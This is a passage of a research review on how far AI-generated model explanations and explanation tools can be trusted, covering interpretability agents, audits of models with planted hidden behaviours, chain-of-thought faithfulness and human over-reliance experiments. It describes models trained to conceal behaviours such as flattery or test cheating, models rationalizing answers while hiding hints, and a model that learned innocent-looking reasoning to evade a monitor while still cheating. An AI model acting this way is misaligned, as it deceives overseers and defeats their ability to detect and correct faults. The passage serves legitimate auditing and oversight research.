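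The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of about 14 per analysis of a part. The researchers compared it with the same Claude model given a fixed set of experimental results and asked for a description in one pass. Both systems came fairly close to the experts without consistently matching them, and the agent had no consistent advantage. On this measure, designing its own experiments did not make the agent's explanations more accurate. The measure may have been too crude, though, because it compared only the final descriptions and ignored the agent's tests of its hypotheses on new kinds of sentences, which the one-pass system could not run.

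After the analysis, the researchers asked Claude what it knew about the Mary and John circuit, without letting it run experiments. Claude listed the individual heads and their published roles, though during the analysis it had given no sign of recognizing the task and most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall the findings, so it shared a source of error with Claude, the explainer. On another task, Claude did not recall the paper but guessed an account close to the published one.

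To see how much memory had contributed, the researchers mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. If Claude had only been reciting from memory, this should have made little difference. Accuracy barely changed until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. Memory alone therefore can't explain the agent's success, but Claude may have stayed accurate at 50% or 60% noise either by relying on memory or by finding the real pattern despite the noise.

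The human answers also had faults. Experts had labelled one head in a small model a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token (a word or piece of a word) just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary passages. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so the label describes something the head often does, but as a prediction of where the head attends most, it would be wrong more than half the time.

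Expert judgement was unreliable in this case, though critics of automation tend to treat it as the standard that tools fall short of. A test that marks agents against published answers can therefore penalize an agent for being right. But an agent that agrees with the experts may only have repeated their mistake, so high agreement is weaker evidence for automation than it looks. People found the error by looking for themselves after the tool and the experts disagreed.

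Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a test that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They scored each grouping of heads from −1 to 1 by how well it fitted the results of the swaps. Over five tasks, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18. The experts beat the agent's average on every task. The agent's best single run beat the experts on three of the five, but its runs varied so much that a person would need a test like this to tell which run to believe. The whole study covers small, older models and only six tasks.

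### Agents that search for planted faults

An agent can't use memorized papers to find a newly planted fault. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flattered every user, some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The researchers also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours.

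An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, questioned each version through an ordinary chat and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess described that behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. Three of the best tools relied on a helper model that wrote many varied prompts and returned the responses.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
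|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Helper that has the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Helper that has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Helper that supplies the opening words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that holds probing conversations | 30.9% |
| Internal adjustment meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

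Even with the best tool, all ten guesses were wrong in 42% of runs. Even a successful run could leave a developer with nine wrong guesses and no indication of which guess was right. Because every model had a planted behaviour, the rates don't measure how often an agent would report a fault in a sound model. For a rough comparison with people, Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective, though that exercise used a single model and the teams had different tools.

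Results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models were trained on thousands of invented documents describing it, and others on example conversations. The best tool found the behaviour in about 87% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training not to confess. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training, the average across all tools was 22%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which of these setups resembles a fault that arises by accident in a commercial model.

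Tools that look inside the model helped only on the easier targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training, but lowered it by between three and four points on models with the stronger training. On one model whose hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with features from a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the tools that used only prompts reached 15.

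The agent often failed to use the evidence it had. In one model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder turned up features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Some tools misled it. Models adjusted for honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Given Petri's summaries, it questioned the model directly only about a third as often, and it missed behaviours that it usually found with chat alone. So an AI auditor can also check less when it has a report to read. Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger agents to make better use of such tools.

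### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the language model Gemma 3 had to explain a short program containing a function that picks a random number from two inputs, named "max" and "min". Gemma misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30, which suggests it had relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

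The researchers automated this kind of investigation. Software collects many responses from a model, an AI model picks out an unexpected behaviour, and an agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to see which edits make the behaviour more or less frequent. A full investigation costs one or two dollars. The researchers trust the measured effect of each edit, because anyone with access to the model can repeat the measurement. They do not treat the written explanations as true, since many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

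These measurements made it possible to test tools that read a model's internals. An agent saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and had to estimate whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a third tool that describes internal activity in words. If a tool explains the behaviour, the agent should predict better with it than without it.

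None of the three tools improved the predictions with either target model or with agents from any of the three companies. The predictions still did not improve after Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool. The agent used the tools, which sometimes supplied a useful fact but at other times missed the relevant one or misled the agent, and these effects cancelled out.

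The same kinds of tool had helped agents find planted faults. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planting a fault leaves a conspicuous trace. For instance, a model trained to conceal a word shows activity for that word in conversations where nobody has mentioned it. The cause of an ordinary mistake is in the prompt, where nothing distinguishes it from the rest of the text. The tools' reports usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, such as the input names and the wrong range, but almost never connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, only 0.6% of the reports from the tool that writes descriptions stated the causal link.

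Defenders of these tools say they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which people can then test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which one tool had done this. In one, a model had answered an English question in Russian, and the tool pointed to faulty training data. They found that in all four cases Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

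The agents could read the model's internals but not alter them, and every behaviour in the test had a cause that someone could find by editing the prompt. Developers use internal tools mainly when editing the prompt can't reveal the cause, for example to learn whether a model has classified a prompt as a test without its output showing this. The tools' failure on the easier problem is evidence that they would also fail on the harder one, but it doesn't prove it.

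### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. It reads like an explanation and takes no extra work to inspect. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain of thought alone is not enough to explain how a model reached its answer. In their view, the steps should be ones that affected the answer, and they should include every important cause and correctly describe how the causes combine.

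Of the three kinds of failure in automated explanations, rationalization is the most misleading. Turpin and colleagues gave two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, prompts with example multiple-choice questions in which the right answer always had the same letter. The models then often chose that letter for new questions even when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and they wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. In another study, researchers put a hint to the answer in the prompt. When the hint changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

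Some chains of thought contain an error that the model corrects without comment. It may calculate one side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 a few lines later. The final answer is right, but it doesn't follow from the written steps. In other cases, the method the model describes differs from the one it used. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found that it combined a rough estimate with something like a memorized table. When asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

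These models date from 2022 to 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that tests with hints can also overstate the problem. They expect some gap to persist, because a network does many things in parallel and a chain of thought is a single sequence of sentences.

The strongest argument for trusting a model's chain of thought is that when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing out the steps, those steps are part of how it computes the answer. Reading a model's reasoning has also exposed cheating during training. To do this, a monitor needs only some sign of bad intent, not a full explanation. But when developers rewarded a model for reasoning that the monitor approved of, it learned to write innocent-looking steps while it went on cheating. How far people can trust a chain of thought therefore depends on the task and on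 how developers trained the model.

Researchers often rely on a model's written reasoning without checking that it is faithful. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. In 21.7% of them, a method or a safety argument depended on the written reasoning being faithful. The same was true of 14 of 35 medical papers and 14 of 37 papers on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. GPT-4o, a language model, classified the papers from excerpts, and the team further verified those in these high-stakes fields. The figures don't measure how often the reasoning was unfaithful.

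### How much a partial search rules out

All of these tests concern explanations that somebody has produced, but a search that finds nothing can also mislead. A survey by Barez and colleagues describes a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no mechanism for deception. Suppose that beforehand there was a 10% chance that the model contained one, that it was equally likely to be anywhere in the computation, and that the team would certainly recognize it if they examined it. The chance that a mechanism exists and lies in the unexamined 70% is then 7%. Finding nothing therefore lowers the chance that one exists from 10% to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.90), or about 7.2%.

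If the team's tools would recognize half of such mechanisms, the risk falls only to 8.6%. Examining 95% of the computation with perfect tools would reduce it to about 0.6%. Starting with the most suspicious parts can reduce the risk by more than the percentage examined suggests, provided that the team can tell which parts are suspicious.

In practice nobody can state the percentage with much confidence, because there is no agreed way to measure how much of a computation an analysis covers. The survey's 30% figure depends on having one. A mechanism may also be in more than one place. Networks often have several routes to the same output, and when researchers block one, another can take over. A team might find and remove a circuit for deception, see the behaviour disappear on its test prompts and report success, while a backup route remains. Several incompatible accounts of a mechanism can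 also fit all the available evidence.

For these reasons, the survey recommends combining any internal analysis with tests of the model's behaviour. A careful statement of what the analysis covered helps only readers who notice it, and participants interviewed for *Explanation Navigator* (2026) often did not recognize that an explanation gives only a partial view of a model.

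## Controlled experiments on trust and decisions

A partial or mistaken explanation does little damage if its readers discount it. To test whether they do, researchers have given people the same kinds of cases with and without explanations. On average, people report slightly more trust when they see explanations, and they get about as many decisions right. In some experiments, explanations also make people accept more of an AI system's advice, including wrong advice.

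### How the experiments work

In the fullest version of the design, some participants judge cases alone, some also see an AI model's advice, and some see the advice with an explanation. To measure the effect of the explanation itself, researchers need to compare the third group with the second, because comparing it with the first measures the combined effect of advice and explanation.

Many researchers measure over-reliance by having each participant decide twice. For example, a loan officer reads a file and records a decision, then sees the model's advice and may change her mind. If she and the model agreed from the start, nobody can tell whether she relied on it, so researchers learn from the files on which they disagreed. When the answer is yes or no, one of them must have been right. Over-reliance is the share of files on which she had the right answer, saw wrong advice and switched to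 it.

In an invented example, an officer working alone gets 70 of 100 files right and the model gets 80. They disagree on 30 files, of which the model gets 20 right and the officer gets 10 right.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers she corrects, out of 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Right answers she gives up, out of 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Final decisions right, out of 100 | 76 | 77 |

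The decision-maker's over-reliance rises from 60% to 90%, yet she makes one more correct decision because she is now closer to copying a model that outperforms her. Measuring accuracy alone would miss this change in her behaviour, which would lead her to make worse decisions if the model got worse.

Asking people to decide before and after seeing the advice also changes the task, because those who have committed to an answer may defend it. Some designers require an initial answer to make people think first. In an ordinary office, the advice is often on the screen from the start.

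### How much trust goes with explanations

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies, most of them about systems other than generative AI. They found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much users trusted it. Under the usual statistical assumptions, this means that about 56% of the people in the more-explainable half of a sample would also be in the more-trusting half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

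This link is weak, and explanations may not be the cause of the trust. People who are inclined to trust machines may also feel that they understand them. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, found signs of this in a loan experiment, where participants' general readiness to trust automation was related to every measure of how well they felt they understood the system. Sometimes trust has little to do with the explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna where residents trusted a carbon-footprint tool largely because researchers had built it rather than a company, and details of how it calculated the footprints made little difference.

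More trust would also be good if the systems deserved it. The second step in the critics' argument is about trust that exceeds reliability, and a correlation between explainability and trust doesn't show how reliable the systems are. Two-thirds of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, so the result also doesn't show what people did with the advice.

### The feeling of understanding

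Experiments that compare what people think they understand with what they can show provide better evidence of false confidence. Psychologists have long known that people believe they understand bicycles or the tides until someone asks them to explain, a bias called the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same illusion in people who used SHAP scores.

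Participants played private lenders on a fictional website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. Red and blue shading showed how far each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. Participants could view other requests, or invent a borrower and see the prediction. Then they wrote down how the model worked, took a test and saw their results. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant they thought they knew which facts mattered more than others. One group of 107 took part online, and a moderator guided another 40 through a slightly shorter version.

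| When participants rated their understanding | Online group | Moderated group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | (no rating) |
| After exploring the SHAP scores | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After taking the test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked which of five ranges the model's estimate would fall into for a given borrower, and two asked which of three borrowers the model would consider most or least risky. Guessing would produce an average of 6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3, or about 1.9 correct answers. The online group averaged 2.7 and the moderated group 2.9, so the participants had learned only enough to answer about one more question correctly than they would have by guessing.

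In the online group, neither writing an explanation of the model nor struggling through the test significantly changed people's confidence. It fell only when they saw their scores, and a loan officer who is shown a model's reasons never gets that feedback. The moderated group did become less confident while writing, perhaps because someone was watching and they put in more effort. They spent about 11 minutes on the task, compared with less than seven for the online group.

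The explanations caused only part of the illusion of understanding. The online participants were already overconfident before they saw any SHAP scores, rating their understanding at 4.33, well above their final rating of 3.64. Seeing the scores raised the initial rating by 0.42. No comparison group took the test without seeing the scores, so the experiment can't show how much real understanding the scores added.

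*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports preliminary results on what people think they can do with an explanation. Participants who saw Shapley scores thought they could use them to learn how to change an outcome, but they could not work out what would happen if a given fact changed, as the argument by Kumar and colleagues would predict. They also overestimated how well they could apply what they had seen to other cases. Counterfactual explanations helped people see what to change but made them worse at generalizing, possibly because they drew attention to a few changeable facts and away from everything else. People generalized much better when they could see the logic of the whole model.

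These findings support a narrower claim than the critics' second step. People overestimated how well they understood a model, which is different from overestimating how often the model is right. A lender who thinks she understands a model may decide it is crude and ignore it.

### Whether people decide better

To combine experiments that use different tasks, researchers convert each result to a common scale, the standardized mean difference. They subtract one group's average score from the other's and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group differ. Most of the syntheses use a version called Hedges' g:

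g = [1 − 3/(4N − 9)] × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the standard deviation across both groups, and N is the total number of participants. Small experiments tend to overestimate differences, and the factor in square brackets corrects for this. It is 0.98 for 40 participants, so the correction is usually small. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

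Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, used this scale to combine 33 studies in which people chose between set answers. People who had advice with explanations did better than people who worked alone by 0.52, but better than people who had the advice without explanations by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), so most of the benefit came from the advice. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, where the standard deviation was 11 percentage points, 0.52 would mean about six more correct decisions in every 100, and 0.09 about one more.

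Even the one extra decision is doubtful. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example by checking whether the researchers had explained how they assigned people to groups and whether they had dropped participants afterwards. Explanations added 0.05 in low-risk studies (not statistically significant), 0.11 in studies with some concerns, and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure fell to 0.07, and its confidence interval then included zero. Only four of the 33 studies were high-risk, so the exact size of the pattern is uncertain, but its direction suggests that the true benefit is smaller than 0.09.

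Haag's figures also count against the strongest form of the critics' case. If explanations usually made people decide much worse than they would with bare advice, the average effect would be clearly negative, but it is near zero. The situation in the invented example could still be occurring, with an officer correcting more of her own mistakes and also giving up more right answers, because Haag measured accuracy, which combines the two effects.

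The type of explanation made little difference. Attribution methods added 0.11 and similar examples added 0.07, while counterfactuals subtracted 0.02, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Medical experts show much the same pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research with clinicians, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI system's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians tried to recognize genetic conditions from photographs of faces. They considered the AI support useful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning, but it had little effect on how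 well they diagnosed. If people like an explanation most when it confirms what they already think, their approval is weak evidence that it helps them find mistakes.

A large synthesis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) appears more favourable. AI agents found, read and coded 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, and the gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. But the comparison was again with people who had no AI. Experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways, such as the task or how good the AI was, and the researchers treat the result as a lead for future experiments rather than proof of a cause. The AI agents may also have miscoded some papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the coding.

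In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 worse than the better of the two did alone. The same team had found a similar shortfall two years earlier, mostly with older kinds of AI. Giving a person the final say, with or without an explanation, therefore often makes decisions somewhat less accurate. An institution may still want a person to answer for the decision, but it can't assume that the person will improve it.

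### When the advice is wrong

Most advice in these experiments is right, so averages across all cases are a poor measure of whether people notice the wrong advice. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues published a randomized trial in the medical journal JAMA that tested this directly. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

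Each clinician saw some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and some from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map on the X-ray that marked the areas the model had used. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy from that baseline, in percentage points.

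| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models' heat maps showed evidence of the bias. In one example from University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the map for a patient without pneumonia highlighted areas outside the lungs because the model was responding to signs of age, such as bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. US regulators had hoped that clinicians who could review a model's reasoning would catch such faults.

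The explanation correctly indicated the fault, but people missed it or did not act on it. A heat map shows which parts of an image a model used but not what it inferred from them, and a busy doctor who sees a coloured collarbone may not think of age. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

When the advice was biased, clinicians who saw the heat maps did slightly better than those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance, with a plausible range from about three points worse to seven points better. The trial therefore does not show that heat maps made clinicians more gullible. The biased advice worsened their performance, and the heat maps did not undo the harm. This is a serious problem for a hospital that relies on explanations as a safeguard, but it is weaker evidence that explanations displace judgement,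 since these clinicians followed the prediction alone just as readily.

The loan experiment by He and colleagues comes closer to supporting that claim. Its 306 participants, recruited from an online platform and mostly without a background in machine learning, each judged ten loan applications. For each one, they decided alone, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on seven of the ten. One group saw only the advice. A second also had a dashboard with five explanation tools, including SHAP and a counterfactual method. A third used the same tools through a chatbot with menus, and a fourth used a version of that chatbot that referred to the three facts each participant had relied on in their first decision. In the fifth group, an agent built on the language model GPT-4 answered questions in ordinary language, chose among the tools and described their results.

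| Group | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Score for keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong (0 to 1) | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 31% | 0.57 | 62% |
| Dashboard | 57% | 0.29 | 65% |
| Menu chatbot | 58% | 0.23 | 67% |
| Chatbot that used their own reasons | 57% | 0.26 | 64% |
| GPT-4 agent | 57% | 0.11 | 63% |

Every group that saw explanations deferred to the AI more than the group that didn't, and was worse at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong. The GPT-4 group was also significantly worse at this than the dashboard group. These scores are rough, because the AI was wrong only three times, so each person had at most three chances to resist a wrong answer. Still, participants were randomly assigned to groups and the differences were large, so explanations did increase over-reliance in this experiment.

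The explanations did not make people's decisions worse overall. The small differences in the last column were not statistically significant, and no group reached the 70% that its members would have scored by always copying the AI. Participants with explanations accepted more correct advice as well as more incorrect advice, though only the menu chatbot group accepted significantly more correct advice than the advice-only group.

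Trust rose less than reliance did. The study by He and colleagues measured trust on three scales. Only ratings of how understandable and predictable the system seemed increased, and only in the dashboard group and the two menu chatbot groups. Ratings of the AI's competence and of trust in general did not change significantly. A researcher using only questionnaires could have concluded that little had changed, even though participants were switching to the AI's answer almost twice as often.

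Haste does not explain why people relied on the AI either. The advice-only group took 22 minutes on average and the GPT-4 group took 62. Yet the GPT-4 group understood least well which facts mattered to the model, as measured against the SHAP ranking, which is itself an imperfect standard. These participants spent much longer looking at the explanations, rather than looking less as the critics' third step describes, and there is no sign that the extra time helped them judge the applications.

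He and colleagues suspect that the interfaces gave people an illusion of explanatory depth. In an exploratory analysis, participants who felt they understood and trusted the system more tended to over-rely on it more. But the researchers didn't measure the illusion as Chromik's team had, by testing people and checking whether their confidence fell, so the illusion remains a plausible guess.

### Where explanations helped

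One of the better results for explanations comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. In this study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions using an AI system's predictions, both alone and with explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's own. Their accuracy, averaged over cancerous and harmless lesions, was 79.9% with the predictions alone and 82.7% with the explanations. The gain was statistically significant but uneven. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

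Familiar language can't be the whole reason for the gain, because an earlier experiment with the same kind of explanation found none. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations increased their trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy further, which a critic would find the more worrying of the two results. Both experiments compared the same doctors with and without explanations, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. Haag excluded experiments of this type for that reason.

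Neither dermatology result shows whether the doctors became better at rejecting wrong advice. Spatola's experiment with reasoning puzzles, in which explanations reduced people's reliance on a chatbot, is more relevant. The kind of task probably explains this reduction, because people can check each step of a proposed solution against the puzzle. A loan officer can't check a SHAP score this way, because nothing in the file shows whether the applicant will repay.

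Feedback may matter as much as the form of the explanation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies in an earlier synthesis by Vaccaro's team, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). It separated experiments in which people learned the right answer after each case from those in which they didn't. Each effect below compares people working with AI against people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

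| Experiments with explanations | Effect | 95% interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| With feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 | 24 |

The first row shows that people who had advice and explanations, but never found out whether they had been right, did worse than the better partner would have done alone. It does not compare them with people who had advice without explanations, so it does not show that explanations made decisions worse. People who also received feedback may have outperformed the better partner, although the interval includes zero. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

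Explanations and feedback might work only in combination, because someone who learns the outcome of each case can notice that the AI tends to be wrong when its explanation looks a certain way. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary punctuation highlighter would be very useful to people who learned the outcomes but useless to those who never did. Chromik's participants, too, became more realistic only when they saw their marks.

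This evidence is still limited because only 10 of the 74 studies included feedback, and none randomly assigned participants to receive it or not. The studies with feedback may also have differed from the others in other ways, though Berger and colleagues found results in the same direction when they accounted for each characteristic considered in the original synthesis. They call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

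Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly from feedback that is late or unreliable. If they are right, explanations will be least helpful in some of the places where institutions most want them. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower will default, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

### From short tasks to real oversight

The typical study in Berger's sample consisted of a single session with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. Such a study can show how people react to an unfamiliar display, but not whether a loan officer grows careless after a year of seeing sensible-looking explanations, or learns from experience that they don't help with self-employed applicants.

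Many participants in these experiments are lay people paid a small fee, and no borrower or patient suffers if they are wrong. They may try less hard than professionals, or know too little to question the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. But expertise does not remove the problem, as clinicians in the JAMA trial showed, and data scientists also misread explanation tools at work.

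Little of this research concerns AI-written accounts of a model's internal parts. The GPT-4 agent comes closest, since it chose explanation tools and turned their output into fluent prose. But its readers were lay people deciding on loans, and it explained single predictions rather than what a neuron or feature does. An engineer who reads an interpretability agent's report has more expertise and can test a claim in it by experiment, but the report is longer, more technical, and about something she can't inspect by eye.

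Researchers have built models with planted faults to test AI auditors, and the same models could be used to test human auditors. Some auditors would work alone, and others would receive a report from an AI agent that would be wrong in a known share of cases. Researchers could then count how many planted faults each group missed and how often the second group ran its own experiment before accepting the report.

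## Observation of people who use the tools at work

Professionals misread explanation tools too, and some use them to persuade themselves to trust a faulty model. At AI companies, where models now write much of the code and help to test other models, people seem to read a smaller share of what the models produce. There is less evidence that their understanding has declined, and very little on whether more errors go undetected.

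### Data scientists and planted errors

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about the problems they often meet when building models. They then planted such problems in US census records from 1994, trained models on the records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore the results.

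None of the eleven participants worked with deep learning. Five used SHAP, and the other six used InterpretML, which draws charts of a generalized additive model. This kind of model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so a chart of the curves shows exactly what the model does.

| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Some people's ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 |
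| One kind of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded in two separate columns | 3 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

The last two were the easiest, because the researchers asked about them almost directly. The first four were hidden in the data, and participants noticed them in 11 of 44 possible cases, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

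The researchers planted the first problem by changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as a careless analyst might do to fill gaps in the records. The models then predicted unusually high incomes at that age, and the charts showed a spike. One participant saw the spike, could not explain it, and decided it made sense. Another ran a statistical test, got the same answer as SHAP and concluded "All's good!" The test used the same altered records, so its agreement with SHAP was no evidence that the records were sound.

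The charts accurately described the age problem in a model that had learned from bad data. People took this accuracy as a reason to trust the model, so a more faithful explanation would not have helped them.

Two participants relied on the tools too little. One of them grew sceptical after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores, and eventually stopped using it. Others trusted a tool they did not fully understand because it was popular and publicly available.

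Every participant had a tool, so this study can't show whether they would have found more problems without one. Someone working only with tables of numbers might have missed the spike at 38.

### When the charts made no sense

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data, models and tools. They could not explore the data themselves, but they saw charts and the results of earlier exploration. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least influential appeared the most important, and vice versa.

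Few participants could say what the charts measured. When a chart explained a single prediction, 5.6% described the score on its axis accurately and another 16.4% described it partly accurately. For the chart that ranked inputs across all predictions, 1.9% described the score accurately and another 1.9% partly accurately. About half the participants did not understand the scores at all, and often mistook them for the model's predictions. The test was demanding, because a person can correctly read off the third most important input without being able to define the score. But some participants also expected the tools to do things no explanation tool could, such as automatically checking a dataset for social bias.

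People who saw the nonsensical, rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, and this effect was stronger among those who used InterpretML. They were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, about as likely to voice suspicions, and about as willing to deploy the model, with no significant differences. Across all the groups, roughly two-thirds thought the model was ready to deploy.

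The charts may not have influenced that judgement much. Most participants who rated the model highly relied on intuition from earlier projects rather than on a careful reading of the explanations. Others made up stories to explain what the charts showed. One person who saw the real charts argued that the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people, because they are more likely to inherit. In *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (MIT Technology Review, 2020), Kaur said it was particularly surprising to see people invent narratives to justify oddities in the data.

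The same article reported that the tools gave participants false confidence, which made them more eager to deploy the models. This claim goes further than the evidence, because the survey had no group without a tool either.

Confidence predicted willingness to deploy, but the relationship depended on what people were confident about. People who felt they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49), so this confidence was partly justified. Confidence that the explanations were reasonable was more concerning. With other factors held constant, each extra point on that seven-point scale went with a deployment rating 0.37 points higher. People with more experience and people who read the charts more accurately gave lower deployment ratings. These analyses were exploratory, and people who already liked the model may have rated its explanations more favourably.

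Experience did not reliably make participants more sceptical of the charts. One participant with four years in machine learning looked at the rearranged charts and saw no "red flags". Another, with two months' experience, worried that the high predictions for people aged about 35 to 39 described one group at one moment and would be wrong as that group aged.

### Surveys of builders in 2025 and 2026

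Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 people about generative AI between October 2025 and April 2026, including 94 builders (developers and members of product teams). Among builders, 53% said that current transparency practices met their needs very well, compared with 49% of policymakers and 28% of ordinary users.

The study's 13 transparency features went well beyond explanation tools and included source citations, confidence indicators, privacy policies and independent audits. The researchers recorded which features people wanted and thought were available, but did not test whether anyone understood a feature or relied on it too much. Builders' satisfaction could mean that they have good tools and use them well, but it is equally compatible with the critics' argument, since Kaur's participants were also content with charts they could not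 describe. Smith and colleagues' evidence that technical users trust explanation tools too much comes from earlier research on data scientists who used LIME and SHAP.

Professionals may have become more aware of the tools' limits since 2020. Most of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed in 2022 already knew that attribution methods disagree.

### How much work AI companies hand over

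Staff at the leading AI companies now use models to write code, run experiments and review the work of other models. Most published figures cover this work as a whole, with no separate numbers for explanation tools. These figures support the critics' case only if people treat an interpretability agent's report much as they treat other AI output.

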